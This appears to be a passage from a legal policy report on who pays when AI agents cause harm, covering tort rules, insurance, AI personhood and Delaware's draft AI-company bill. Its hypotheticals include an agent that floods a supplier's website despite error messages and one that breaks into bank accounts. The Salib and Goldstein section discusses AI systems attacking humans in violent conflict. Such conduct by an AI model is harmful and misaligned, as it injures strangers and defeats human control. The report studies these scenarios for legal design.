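New Jersey's A5607 is stricter. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that it would give chatbot providers a duty to ensure that their products do not injure users. A provider could be liable even if it took all reasonable care. The bill covers general-purpose and customer-service chatbots and applies to both developers and businesses that make a chatbot available. An Assembly committee approved it 5 to 1, with one abstention, in October 2026, and it was before another committee in mid-November.

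Most of the recent state laws do much less. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that by July 2026, state legislators had introduced over a hundred bills on companion chatbots that year and enacted fourteen. The enacted laws mostly require warnings and safeguards.

A5607 protects users, however, and the wholesaler never used the shop's chatbot. If the agent gave a customer dangerous advice about a cleaning product, the shop's company and the builder might both have to compensate the customer, even without proof that either was careless. The bill isn't designed for people who are harmed by an agent's actions but never talk to it.

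### Treating the agent like an employee

Some scholars would hold businesses liable for their AI agents' acts under the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. Alexander and colleagues cite a 2020 article by Anat Lior that develops this analogy between AI agents and employees. An employer can be liable for a clerk's mistake without having foreseen it, so the analogy largely avoids the foreseeability problem that *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) and *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) both describe.

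The wholesaler would still have to show that the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a human clerk had done the same. Mukherjee and Chang suggest a way to gather evidence about an AI system's conduct without assuming it has a mind. Courts would look at how the system pursued its goal in place of intent, what it predicted in place of foresight, and its safety features in place of care. If the logs showed that the wholesaler's website had started returning error messages and that the agent responded by sending more requests, that would look a lot like a clerk ignoring a warning. Mukherjee and Chang would use this evidence to trace fault back to particular humans, but it would work equally well for deciding whether an agent's conduct was wrongful.

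Copying the employment rule too closely would cause a different problem, because employers usually aren't liable when a worker does something unconnected with the job. Checking prices is clearly part of running a shop. But if the agent had started breaking into bank accounts, the owner could argue that this was not part of its task, and might escape liability for the acts that people fear most. A legislature that adopted the analogy would do better to drop this exception.

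An AI agent can also be seen as an independent contractor, like an outside accountant. Customers usually don't have to pay for a contractor's wrongs. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts examine who did the planning in each case. If the human decided what to do and the AI carried out the instructions, the AI was a tool, and ordinary product law should apply. In one of the article's cases, the planning resembles a contractor's, and the developer is liable. This approach reflects real differences in how people use agents, but it requires good records of each interaction and would make cases slow and expensive. The article accepts that strict liability serves victims better when such records are unavailable.

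The employee rule gives the wholesaler a strong claim against the shop's company, but the wholesaler would collect very little money. The rule works much better against a bank or an airline.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under a true strict-liability rule, the developer would pay for harm its agent caused, and the victim would not have to prove carelessness, a defect or a wrongful act. According to *Acting with AI*, the law professor David Vladeck argued in a 2014 article that strict liability may become the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the same article to show that ordinary product law suits autonomous machines. Vladeck held both views, because he thought product law worked when someone could trace an accident to a defect but wanted strict liability for accidents that nobody could explain.

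American courts already impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Checking prices isn't one of them, so a legislature would have to define which agents the rule covers. Altman's idea would cover models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed making operators of "high-risk" AI strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance. The proposal capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. Even if that rule had covered the shop's agent, the wholesaler would have recovered only about a tenth of its loss.

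A developer may be unable to pay too, and Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Compulsory insurance would require a developer, or a business or individual using an agent, to buy cover first, as drivers must in most countries. (Some proposals would instead have an AI entity hold the policy itself.)

Insurance can also prevent accidents. Suppose that each shop agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a $10 million loss:

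- The expected harm is $1,000 a year.
- A company with only $50,000 can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $5 a year.
- A precaution that costs $100 and halves the risk would save strangers about $500 a year but save the company only $2.50. The company has no financial reason to take it.
- An insurer that had to pay the full $10 million would charge at least $1,000, and could offer a discount of about $500 for the precaution. The company would then take it.

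The policy has to be large enough. With only $1 million of cover, the discount would be about $50, so the company would again skip the $100 precaution.

Insurers would also have to estimate the risk, and they have little experience with harm caused by AI agents. They have decades of data on car crashes, which mostly happen one at a time. But if thousands of shops use the same agent, one bad update could cause thousands of claims on the same day. The American rules for nuclear power offer a partial answer. Each operator must buy a large private policy, and if an accident exceeds that coverage, all operators contribute to a common fund. That works for a few dozen well-known companies, but collecting from every small AI developer would be much harder.

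The new EU directive does not require anyone to buy insurance. Member states may set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where the liable company is insolvent. The Commission must review the directive by December 2030 and examine whether product liability insurance is available.

### What each rule would give the wholesaler

The table assumes that the shop's company uses the agent and that the wholesaler overcomes the objection to purely financial losses.

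| Rule | Who would pay | What the wholesaler must prove |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Whoever was careless | Carelessness, causation and foreseeability |
| EU product directive | Nobody | It cannot claim, because it is a company |
| American product liability | The builder | A defective design that caused the crash |
| New Jersey's A5607 | Nobody | It cannot claim, because it was not a user |
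| Employee rule | The shop's company, until its money runs out | That the agent's conduct would have been wrongful in a human clerk |
| Strict liability with insurance | The builder or its insurer, up to any limit | That the agent caused the crash |

### Developer or deployer

Economists usually want to put a loss on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost, which for AI agents is often the developer. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) observes that autonomous systems shift control from users to producers. For example, a passenger in a driverless car has almost no control over it, unlike the driver of an ordinary car. The builder of the shop's agent could add a request limit once and protect every website its customers' agents visit. The builder also hears about accidents from all its customers, while the shop's owner may never see more than one.

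The argument for making deployers pay is that they decide what an agent does, how much money and access it has, and how much they use it. A flower shop might run its agent for an hour a week, while a shop in a price war runs its agent day and night. If developers bear all the losses, they will raise their prices for both, and the careful florist will pay for accidents caused by the reckless shop, which then has little reason to change. A developer can reduce this problem by charging more for risky uses if it runs the agents on its own computers, but not if it sells copies of the software.

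The choice between holding the developer or the deployer liable matters when the shop's company can't pay. The owner then doesn't care much about a $10 million risk and won't pay extra for a safer agent, so the builder has no reason to offer one. If the company could pay, the choice should in theory hardly matter, because developers and deployers can bargain with each other, though the wholesaler has no part in that bargain. If the law made the shop liable, the owner would pay less for an agent without safeguards, and the builder would have a reason to add them. If the law made the builder liable, the builder could demand safe use in its contract.

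That is a strong reason to make developers liable to strangers, at least where the deployer is small and uninsured. It is weaker where the positions are reversed, such as when a hospital chain uses an agent from a start-up with six employees. Making developer and deployer jointly liable would cover both cases. The victim would collect from whichever could pay, and the two could then divide the cost. The EU directive makes manufacturers and other suppliers jointly liable when they share responsibility for a product, but it does not extend this liability to businesses that only use the product.

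Under joint liability, rich developers would often pay for harm that was mostly a customer's fault. Opponents also argue that full liability would discourage useful systems, since a developer cannot charge for all the good its product does for other people. This argument is fair for a medical agent that makes discoveries anyone may use, but weaker for the shop's agent, which mainly benefits people who pay for it.

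### Models that anyone can download

Developer liability is hardest to apply to *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, change and run. The developer doesn't know who is using the model, can't switch off a dangerous copy and often earns nothing from it. If the developer were liable for harm from every later use, it could not estimate the cost or charge users enough to cover it. A company might well stop publishing its models, which would hurt researchers and small businesses that don't want to depend on a few large suppliers.

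However, a developer knows before it publishes a model that it cannot take it back, which is a reason to take more care before release. If open-weight models were exempt from liability, a company could also avoid the rules by publishing its model, and victims could hold only the model's user liable.

One compromise would make developers liable for defects present at release and anyone who changes a model liable for those changes. The EU directive comes close to this, because anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software, but only if the developer creates or supplies it outside any commercial activity. That exempts a student's hobby project but probably not a free model that a company publishes to attract customers. Januschewsky reads the exemption roughly this way but says he is not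 certain.

It is less clear when a developer's responsibility for a published model ends. Under the directive, a manufacturer still controls a product if it can supply updates. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't make anybody install it. Courts will have to decide whether this ability counts as control.

Suppose a consultant downloads a free model that slows down when a website returns errors. He retrains it to keep going and sells it to the online shop under his own brand. If it then corrupts the retired teacher's photographs, the original developer can show that the model did not have the defect when it was released. The teacher has a good claim against the consultant, but the directive doesn't require the consultant to be able to pay.

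## Giving an AI agent legal personality, directly or through a company

Attribution rules assign liability for an AI agent's harm to an existing person or company. Some scholars and officials would instead create a new defendant. A legislature could make the agent a legal person with its own money, or people could put the agent in charge of a company, which is already a legal person. Either way, the wholesaler would have someone to sue for its $10 million. How much it collected would depend on how much money the new defendant had and whether the people behind it had to add more.

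### From a trustee to "electronic persons"

In 1992 Lawrence Solum, an American legal theorist, used a thought experiment to explore giving an AI legal personality directly. A human trustee relies more and more on an AI system to manage a trust, until somebody setting up a new trust wants to appoint the system alone. One objection is that a trustee is liable for its mistakes and a program has no money to pay damages. Solum replied that it could carry insurance. Another is that a trustee needs judgement when something happens that the trust's founder never considered. Solum thought the strength of this objection depended on what AI systems would be able to do.

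Brensing finds Solum's article of limited practical use because it predates modern machine learning. AI systems have since become far better at handling the unexpected, but they still own nothing, so the question of how damages would be paid is still unresolved.

Proponents of limited personhood now usually argue that victims should be paid even when negligence law holds neither an agent's owner nor its builder responsible for a harm (the liability gap). If the agent were a legal person with assets or insurance, a court could order it to pay without finding that a human was careless. Companies are legal persons without minds, so proponents argue that an agent wouldn't need one either. They therefore want legislatures to make some agents legal persons and require them to hold assets or insurance.

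The weakest step in the argument for personhood is from "the victim should be paid" to "the agent should pay". An agent starts with no money, so a human or a company has to supply it. A legislature could make that human or company pay the victim directly, and require insurance if necessary. Personhood improves on this only when nobody can find whoever funded the agent. If it also protects the funder's other assets, it can leave the victim worse off.

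In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Other options were compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Manufacturers, owners and users who paid into the fund might receive limited liability, so the options included protection for the humans involved as well as a new defendant.

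More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to legal personality for robots in an open letter in April 2018. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They argued that a status modeled on a human being's might give robots rights to dignity or pay, while one modeled on a company's would require humans to represent and direct the robot.

Alexander and colleagues lend some support to the point about companies by describing corporate persons as devices for arranging liability among people. They argue that even when a river becomes a legal person, that person is really an organisation of humans with duties towards the river. But this describes how legislatures have used the form so far, and a fund with no humans behind it might still be able to pay damages.

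The Commission did not take up the idea. In a 2020 resolution that proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, the Parliament itself called legal personality for AI systems unnecessary.

### The slave's fund in Roman law

The separate fund that some advocates propose for AI agents has an ancient model in the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave traded with but did not own. The slave's creditors could claim no more from the master than the fund's value, after he subtracted whatever the slave owed him. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital version for robots, which would let people trade with a machine without knowing its owner's finances.

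The limit had exceptions. A master who appointed a slave to run a business was fully liable for the business's contracts, and a master who profited from a deal had to give up the profit. Under these rules, the shop's owner, who gave the agent $50,000 and told it to run the shop, would probably owe the suppliers the full debt.

The fund also covered contracts rather than wrongs. If a slave injured a stranger or damaged property, the master had to pay the damages or hand over the slave to the victim. If the master had known about the wrong and could have prevented it, he lost the second option and had to pay. The wholesaler is in the stranger's position, but receiving the shop's agent would not help it, since a copy is worth little and the owner could start another. Roman law thus supports a limited fund for creditors who chose to deal with the agent, but gives much less support for applying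 that limit to people the agent harms by accident.

### Limited personhood and its critics

Recent proposals try to specify what legal personality should involve. Novelli, whose 2023 work Brensing summarises, argues that civil law could give AI systems limited personhood to help distribute liability among the many parties involved. Hadfield and Koh would let people sue an agent in its own name, provided it controlled assets a court could seize. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to have a duty to refuse unlawful instructions, which would not require them to own anything.

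Brensing would put each AI system in an operating company with a fixed purpose, under a holding company that humans control and that bears the final liability. Brensing is preparing a pilot with European limited companies. This structure improves on a fund with nobody behind it, but a holding company normally has limited liability too. Unless the holding company has substantial assets of its own, neither company will be able to pay the wholesaler.

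Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose legal rights for AI systems for a different purpose, to reduce the risk of violent conflict with humans. They expect AI systems as capable as humans to have goals that humans do not want, which could lead to such conflict. They argue that existing law adds to the risk because an AI that cannot own property or enforce agreements has little to lose by attacking, and humans who expect an attack have a reason to strike first. They would let these systems make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs, so that both sides gain more from continued trade than from fighting.

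If seizing the other side's resources is worth 100 units once and trade is worth 15 a year, peace is the better choice for anyone who expects to trade for at least seven years. If the AI could gain 10,000 units by attacking, the same trade would have to last for centuries to be worth more. The argument therefore depends on humans continuing to have something the AI wants to buy. It also requires courts that can hold a very capable AI to its contracts, and humans who would keep theirs.

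Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) reject legal personality for AI agents, arguing in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that machines are not the kind of thing that can have or lack rights. They consider corporate rights a closer legal comparison than human rights, and a warning, because corporate rights have strengthened companies at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. They fear that robot rights would likewise protect the firms that make the robots.

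Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, has compared legal status for the most advanced systems to citizenship for hostile extraterrestrials. He thinks humans must remain able to switch such systems off. A legislature could meet this concern by letting an agent own property and be sued without giving it a right to keep running. That wouldn't satisfy Salib and Goldstein, whose argument requires AI systems to have some confidence that their gains are secure.

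### An LLC with no members

An AI agent might not need a new legal status if it could run a company alone. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee (2024) imagines a law that would recognise AI as a person able to serve as a director, partner or manager. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued a decade earlier that American law already allowed something close to this.

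Bayern's method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible form popular with small businesses. Its owners are called members, and a contract called the operating agreement sets most of its internal rules. The method has four steps:

1. A human founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular AI system decides.
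3. The founder transfers money, software and anything else the system needs to the LLC.
4. The founder resigns, leaving an LLC with no members that still has to follow its operating agreement.

The AI system would control a company, which is a legal person, without being one itself. Statutes that deny AI legal personhood wouldn't obviously prevent this, since even Idaho's preserves the status of companies.

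The last step is the doubtful one, because the uniform model statute that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern replies that founders can change most of the statute's rules, including this one, in the operating agreement. If a court disagreed, the founder could set up two LLCs and make each the only member of the other.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI regulation, replied that Bayern reads individual clauses in isolation. He argued that legislators wrote these statutes for businesses with owners, and that a judge would be reluctant to find that they had accidentally authorised ownerless ones. Scherer is probably right about most judges, but Bayern has a real argument from the statutes' wording, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

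Officials have also disagreed about how much of this an AI agent could do alone. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an agent probably could not *start* an LLC because of the "human touches" involved, according to Government Technology. Bayern's method avoids this problem because a human does the paperwork and then leaves the company.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted that Bayern's method could work and saw it as a danger. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), he predicted that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, because nobody in charge would fear prison. The software could also trade under a company's name, which would hide that no human was in control. If one state banned such companies, they could re-register in another, and states that earn registration fees would be reluctant to refuse them.

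Brensing thinks laws requiring companies to report their real owners have partly addressed these concerns. These laws now do much less in the United States, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed there.

Few ordinary businesses would want Bayern's arrangement, because a founder who resigns gives up the profits. The shop's owner can instead remain the only member, let the agent make the decisions, and keep the profits and limited liability. The wholesaler is therefore more likely to have trouble with an ordinary company like this than with one set up Bayern's way.

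### Organisations run by software

Courts and legislatures have some experience with a related kind of organisation, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A DAO holds money under rules written in software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and people who hold its tokens can usually vote on what it does. The software normally follows fixed rules, so a DAO is not an AI agent, but DAO founders have often hoped that no one would be liable for it.

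Wyoming let decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) register as LLCs in 2021, which gives their members limited liability. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that several states now recognise such businesses. Wyoming lets software manage the company only if somebody can update the software. A DAO dissolves if it goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action.

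The Ooki DAO had not registered. Its founders had run a trading platform through a company, then handed control to token holders in 2021, hoping to put it beyond regulators' reach. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, sued the DAO for illegal trading and delivered the court papers partly through the help chat on its website. In 2022 a federal judge in California ruled that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. The DAO never defended itself, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay about $644,000.

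The court entered judgment against the DAO and did not order individual token holders to pay. The regulator, however, treated the two founders as personally liable members, and they and their old company settled for $250,000.

A ruling about Lido, another DAO, went further in exposing participants to liability. Andrew Samuels had lost money on Lido's tokens and sued the DAO and several of its large investors. In November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria allowed the claim to continue on the theory that Lido was a general partnership, the default status of people who run a business together for profit without registering. Each partner is liable for all the partnership's debts. The judge found that Samuels had alleged enough to treat three investment firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, as partners, but dismissed the claims against a fourth. Samuels had not yet had to prove his allegations, so none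 of the firms had to pay anything at that stage.

These cases follow Chief Justice Taney's reasoning in *Bank of Augusta* that people who trade together without a corporation's protection are personally liable for the debts of their business. The software did not remove their liability, but registering as an LLC probably would have. Partnership law applies only when people run a business together, so it would not help against an agent like Lucy, which has a wallet but no known participants.

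### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware is considering a company form designed for AI agents. Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution in July 2025 asking the state's AI commission to draft a law, according to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). The resulting 36-page draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced it. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need three fifths of the votes in each house to pass.

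The bill would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. The AIC would be the legal person, and an AI agent would manage it. The AIC could sue, own property and pursue any lawful business except banking. At first, AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial lasting 30 months. A committee that includes the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice would choose the participants, and could exempt them from particular state rules if the responsible agency agreed.

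Every AIC would have exactly one member and would dissolve if it had none. The member could not be another AIC. The law would therefore rule out both Bayern's ownerless company and two AICs that owned each other.

The bill also addresses a machine's state of mind. It presumes that an AIC knows whatever its agent knows or can work out, and that the agent intended its actions and any consequences a prudent human would have foreseen. If the wholesaler's website had been returning error messages, the shop's AIC would find it hard to claim ignorance. These presumptions would help a victim more than anything in the four enacted non-personhood statutes.

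An AIC would have powers only within a "reasonably detailed" statement of its purpose. This would bring back something like the old purpose clause, which stopped limiting other companies more than a century ago. The member would be liable if they knew or should have known that the AIC was doing business outside its purpose. But this rule would probably not help the wholesaler, because checking competitors' prices is part of running a shop.

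The main protection for victims is a rule that an AIC must be "adequately capitalized". Its assets must exceed its debts by a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash. It must also have enough capital for its kind of business and be able to pay its bills. The secretary of state would set the minimum, and the bill contains no suggested figure.

The bill is less clear about what happens after a large accident. The member must add money whenever the AIC needs it to remain adequately capitalised, and creditors may enforce that duty. If the AIC owed $10 million, the wholesaler could argue that the member had to add about that much. But under another clause, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. The bill's principal drafter, the lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that this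 liability shield is the incentive to take part. A court would probably not read the duty to add money so broadly that it destroyed the shield, but the drafters should specify which clause prevails.

Even if the wholesaler won that argument, the member might be unable to pay. Only Delaware entities may apply to the sandbox, so the shop's owner would first have to form an entity such as an LLC, which would then become the AIC's member. The applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies. After that, the bill relies on the LLC to keep the AIC funded but doesn't clearly require the LLC itself to stay solvent.

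The bill has more safeguards for people who deal with an AIC than for strangers. Before a transaction, the AIC must disclose its liability shield, the date the test ends and where to complain. The committee must also consider whether the plan protects trading partners if the test fails. Applicants must describe the risks to everyone else, but the bill does not require insurance against those risks. One definition seems to limit an AIC's trading partners to organisations, which would stop the shop from selling a mug to an individual. This may be a drafting mistake.

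Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) defend the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the state's partnership with industry. They argue that autonomous businesses will appear anyway, and that banning them in America would push them offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A registered AIC has a known owner, a log of its actions and an address where a victim can serve a lawsuit, and officials can shut it down.

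AI agents are beginning to run businesses. Quinn describes Luna, an agent that chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff at a San Francisco shop. This is a good argument for registration and logs, but it doesn't explain why owners also need limited liability. Owners might not volunteer for the trial without it, but in that case limited liability is an incentive to take part, and strangers bear some of the losses.

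Delaware has its own financial interest in the plan. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit". LoPucki's warning about states that compete for registrations looks reasonable. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the article promoting the plan came from an official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it.

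On 26 October, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Meyer for documents about the plan. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on what states do, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considered the liability shield too generous and poorly justified. Whether it is too generous depends largely on the minimum capital required.

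### How much money makes an owner careful

Suppose the shop's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million harm to a stranger. Testing and monitoring would cost $50,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2%. The expected harm would fall from $100,000 to $20,000 a year. The precautions are worth buying because this $80,000 reduction exceeds their cost.

If the owner's company has only $1 million, precautions reduce its own expected loss from $10,000 to $2,000. The owner would be spending $50,000 to save $8,000, so it skips the precautions. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It can arise without bad intent, because the owner is only comparing costs as any business does.

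More capital restores the incentive to take care. The precautions reduce the chance of an accident by 0.8 percentage points, so an owner with $6.25 million at stake saves an expected $50,000 by taking them, which is what they cost. An owner with more at stake would gain.

Now suppose the owner divides the business and the $6.25 million equally among ten companies. The total chance of an accident is still 1%, and an accident at any of them still costs a stranger $10 million. But the victim can collect only the $625,000 held by the company responsible. The precautions again save the owner much less than they cost.

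| Who bears the risk | Most the owner loses in one accident | Yearly saving from care | Worth $50,000 to the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner with full liability who can pay | $10 million | $80,000 | Yes |
| One company with $1 million | $1 million | $8,000 | No |
| One company with $6.25 million | $6.25 million | $50,000 | Just |
| Ten companies with $625,000 each | $625,000 | $5,000 | No |

The right minimum depends on the cost of precautions. If the same precautions cost $72,000, they would still be worth buying, but the owner would buy them only if the company had at least $9 million. Delaware's secretary of state would have to estimate such figures for businesses that nobody has run before. A high minimum would also exclude most small shops, unless insurance could count towards it.

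Splitting would be difficult in Delaware's sandbox because the committee must approve every AIC. It might become easier if the trial succeeds, since Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to then move the form into the state's ordinary law. Some designs include splitting. In Okuno and Okuno's 2025 proposal, as Brensing describes it, one LLC would look after an AI model, and each use of the model would be a legally separate unit with its own assets and debts.

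### Many companies, one model

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines these incentives in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks when it is compatible with proper care. His first concern is that creating another AI entity costs almost nothing, so splitting into several entities makes a capital rule for each one ineffective.

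His second concern is that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect can make them all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 shops, each owned by a separate company with $50,000 in assets, use one developer's agent, and that there is a 1% chance each year that a bad update makes every shop do $1 million of damage. The total harm would be $1 billion, of which the companies could pay $50 million.

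Only the developer can fix the update. If better testing cost $7 million a year and cut the chance to 0.2%, it would prevent $8 million of expected harm, so it would be worth doing. But a developer that bore 5% of the $950 million left unpaid would save only $380,000. It would have to bear around nine tenths of the unpaid loss before the testing made financial sense.

The 5% figure comes from finance. A bank that bundles its loans and sells them to investors must generally keep at least 5% of the risk, so that it has a reason to lend carefully. Zucca compares an AI developer to that bank and the victims to its investors. The comparison understates the victims' claim to protection, because investors choose what to buy and can demand a lower price, while a victim like the wholesaler never agreed to take any risk. He concludes that developers should bear nearly all of the loss that the companies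 using their models cannot pay. If nobody can check how careful a developer has been, it should bear the full harm from its defects.

His third concern is the kind of capital rule that regulators use for insurers. European insurers must hold enough to survive all but the worst one year in 200, a 99.5% standard. Under that standard, the company in the single-shop example would have to hold $10 million against a 1% chance of losing that amount. If precautions cut the chance to 0.2%, the loss would fall outside the standard, and the company would not have to hold anything for it. The company would then gain nothing under the rule by cutting the chance further, and a victim of the remaining risk might find no money. Such a rule can miss rare failures that thousands of companies share.

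Zucca proposes remedies rather than concluding that limited liability for AI entities is always a mistake. He would treat all entities under common control as one when a victim brings a claim, which would undo the split into ten companies. He would also make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay claims, so the firm that wrote a bad update would bear its cost. He would judge capital rules by whether they encourage care as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

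### When courts disregard the company

Even without a law like Ohio's bill, courts sometimes pierce the corporate veil. They look for an owner who treated the company's bank account as their own, stripped out its money or used the company to commit fraud. Giving the company too little capital also counts against an owner, though in most states it is rarely enough by itself. Delaware's courts are especially reluctant to pierce the veil and generally require fraud or a similar injustice in how the company was used.

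*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) closely resembles the example of the ten companies. John Walkovszky was run over by a New York taxi that belonged to one of ten companies in which William Carlton owned shares. Each company had two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. Walkovszky argued that the companies were really one business and that Carlton should pay personally. New York's highest court ruled that his complaint against Carlton was insufficient. It accepted that companies operating as a single business might have to answer for one another, but holding Carlton personally liable required more, such as proof that he was running the business for himself without regard for the companies. The majority thought that the legislature should raise the compulsory insurance if it was too low.

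Victims who never chose to deal with a company do not seem more likely to reach its owners than people who did. The law professor Robert Thompson examined about 1,600 American cases in 1991 and found that courts disregarded the company and held its owners liable in roughly 40% of them, less often in tort cases than in contract cases. People had thought these cases worth litigating, so the figures do not measure the risk to an ordinary owner.

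The wholesaler would probably fail if the shop's owner had kept separate accounts and left the original $50,000 in the company. It would have a better chance if the owner had emptied the account after hearing about the crash. It could still sue the owner for the owner's own carelessness, a claim that the Delaware General Assembly's draft expressly preserves.

The draft would give capital a larger role than it has in ordinary company law. If an AIC was adequately capitalised when its agent acted, a victim could not hold the member liable merely by arguing that the company was the member's instrument. The member would lose that protection if the AIC was undercapitalised. If the minimum were $50,000, the shop's owner could meet it cheaply and be safer than with an ordinary LLC. A minimum of several million dollars would give the wholesaler either substantial funds to recover from in the AIC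 or a much stronger claim against its member.

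## What the corporate measures and the AI rules share, and where they differ

Delaware's draft law would let AI agents run companies while shielding the owners from the companies' debts. Hawaii and Montana have taken a power away from ordinary companies, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have declared that AI systems are not persons. All these states rely on their authority to decide what counts as a legal person and what that person can do. But Hawaii's Act 11 does not mention AI, and the four non-personhood statutes do not mention elections. The similarities are inferred from the laws' wording, and their sponsors have not claimed them.

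| | Political spending laws (Hawaii, Montana) | Non-personhood statutes (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah, Tennessee) |
|---|---|---|
| What the state withholds | One power | Legal personality as a whole |
| Can the entity own property? | Yes | No |
| Can a victim sue it? | Yes | No |
| Who is behind it? | Owners, directors and officers | Whoever other laws make responsible |
| Penalty | Suspension or dissolution in Hawaii, loss of charter privileges in Montana | None |
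| Entities from other states | Covered expressly | No special rule |

### What the two kinds of law have in common

In its findings for Act 11, the Hawaii State Legislature called the creation of a corporation "a privilege granted by the State, not a natural right". Idaho's statute that AI "shall not be granted personhood" also treats legal status as something the state grants. However, taking back a power is legally riskier than never granting it. A company can point to its charter and its investors' expectations, as the trustees did in *Dartmouth College*. No AI system has had a legal status to lose, so nobody can make that argument against Tennessee.

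Both kinds of law work largely by defining terms. Hawaii's Act 11 leaves election spending out of "artificial-person powers", and Tennessee leaves AI out of "person". Changing a definition is efficient because it affects every statute that uses the term, but it changes only the legal effect of an action. A company with a bank account can still pay for an advertisement, and an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can still spend what is in it. Hawaii therefore added sanctions. Tennessee had no conduct to punish, but its statute also gives victims nothing they can enforce.

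Supporters of both kinds of law want people to remain accountable. Moore hopes to stop donors from hiding behind shell companies, and Oklahoma's Cody Maynard wants to stop companies from blaming their AI. Yet neither kind of law holds a particular person liable. Hawaii's sanctions all fall on the organisation, so a director who orders an illegal advertisement faces none of them. Act 11 even exempts election spending from the section of Hawaii's corporation statute that lets a company sue an officer over an act beyond the company's powers. A claim that the director broke some other duty to the company might still be possible.

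Entities from other states are a problem for both. Act 11 covers them expressly, but the non-personhood statutes don't, and this could matter soon. Suppose Delaware passes its bill and one of its new artificial intelligence companies starts doing business in Utah. Utah's statute bars its courts from recognising an AI system as a person, but the Delaware entity is a company. American states ordinarily recognise each other's companies, so a Utah judge would probably recognise this one. *From Slaves to Synths?* similarly predicts that if one country gave AI systems some kind of personality, other countries would probably recognise it.

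### What a company has that an AI agent lacks

A Hawaii company that loses the power to buy election advertisements can still be sued, so Act 11 does not weaken the wholesaler's claim against the shop's company. If Hawaii had declared that companies were not persons, creditors would have had to sue the members one by one, as they once did with partnerships.

A state that denies AI systems legal personality therefore needs another rule to determine who can be sued for the harm they cause. Utah has at least part of such a rule. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, lists a 2025 Utah law that, like California's AB 316, stops companies from blaming harm to consumers on an AI system's autonomy.

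Governments can influence a company by threatening its owners with losses, prosecuting its officers or seizing its assets. An AI agent has no shareholders or officers of its own and usually no assets, but its developer can retrain it and its operator can switch it off. A legislature can require a built-in limit on how often each copy of an agent contacts a website, but it can't build a similar limit into a board of directors. In this respect, AI agents may be easier to regulate than companies, at least while somebody controls them.

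### Chesterman and Harari on the analogy

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now. He rejects some advocates' argument that if a company can be a person to make trade easier, a machine can be one to make liability easier. He says the analogy "fails in crucial respects" because companies consist of people, and their decisions ultimately lead back to human agents and shareholders. AI systems, by contrast, are artefacts whose behaviour may be opaque even to their makers.

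Chesterman gives the example of a driverless car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, which would be an empty formality if the car owned nothing. Chesterman also expects AI persons to worsen the known problems of limited liability, because developers could build autonomy into a system and then disclaim control over it.

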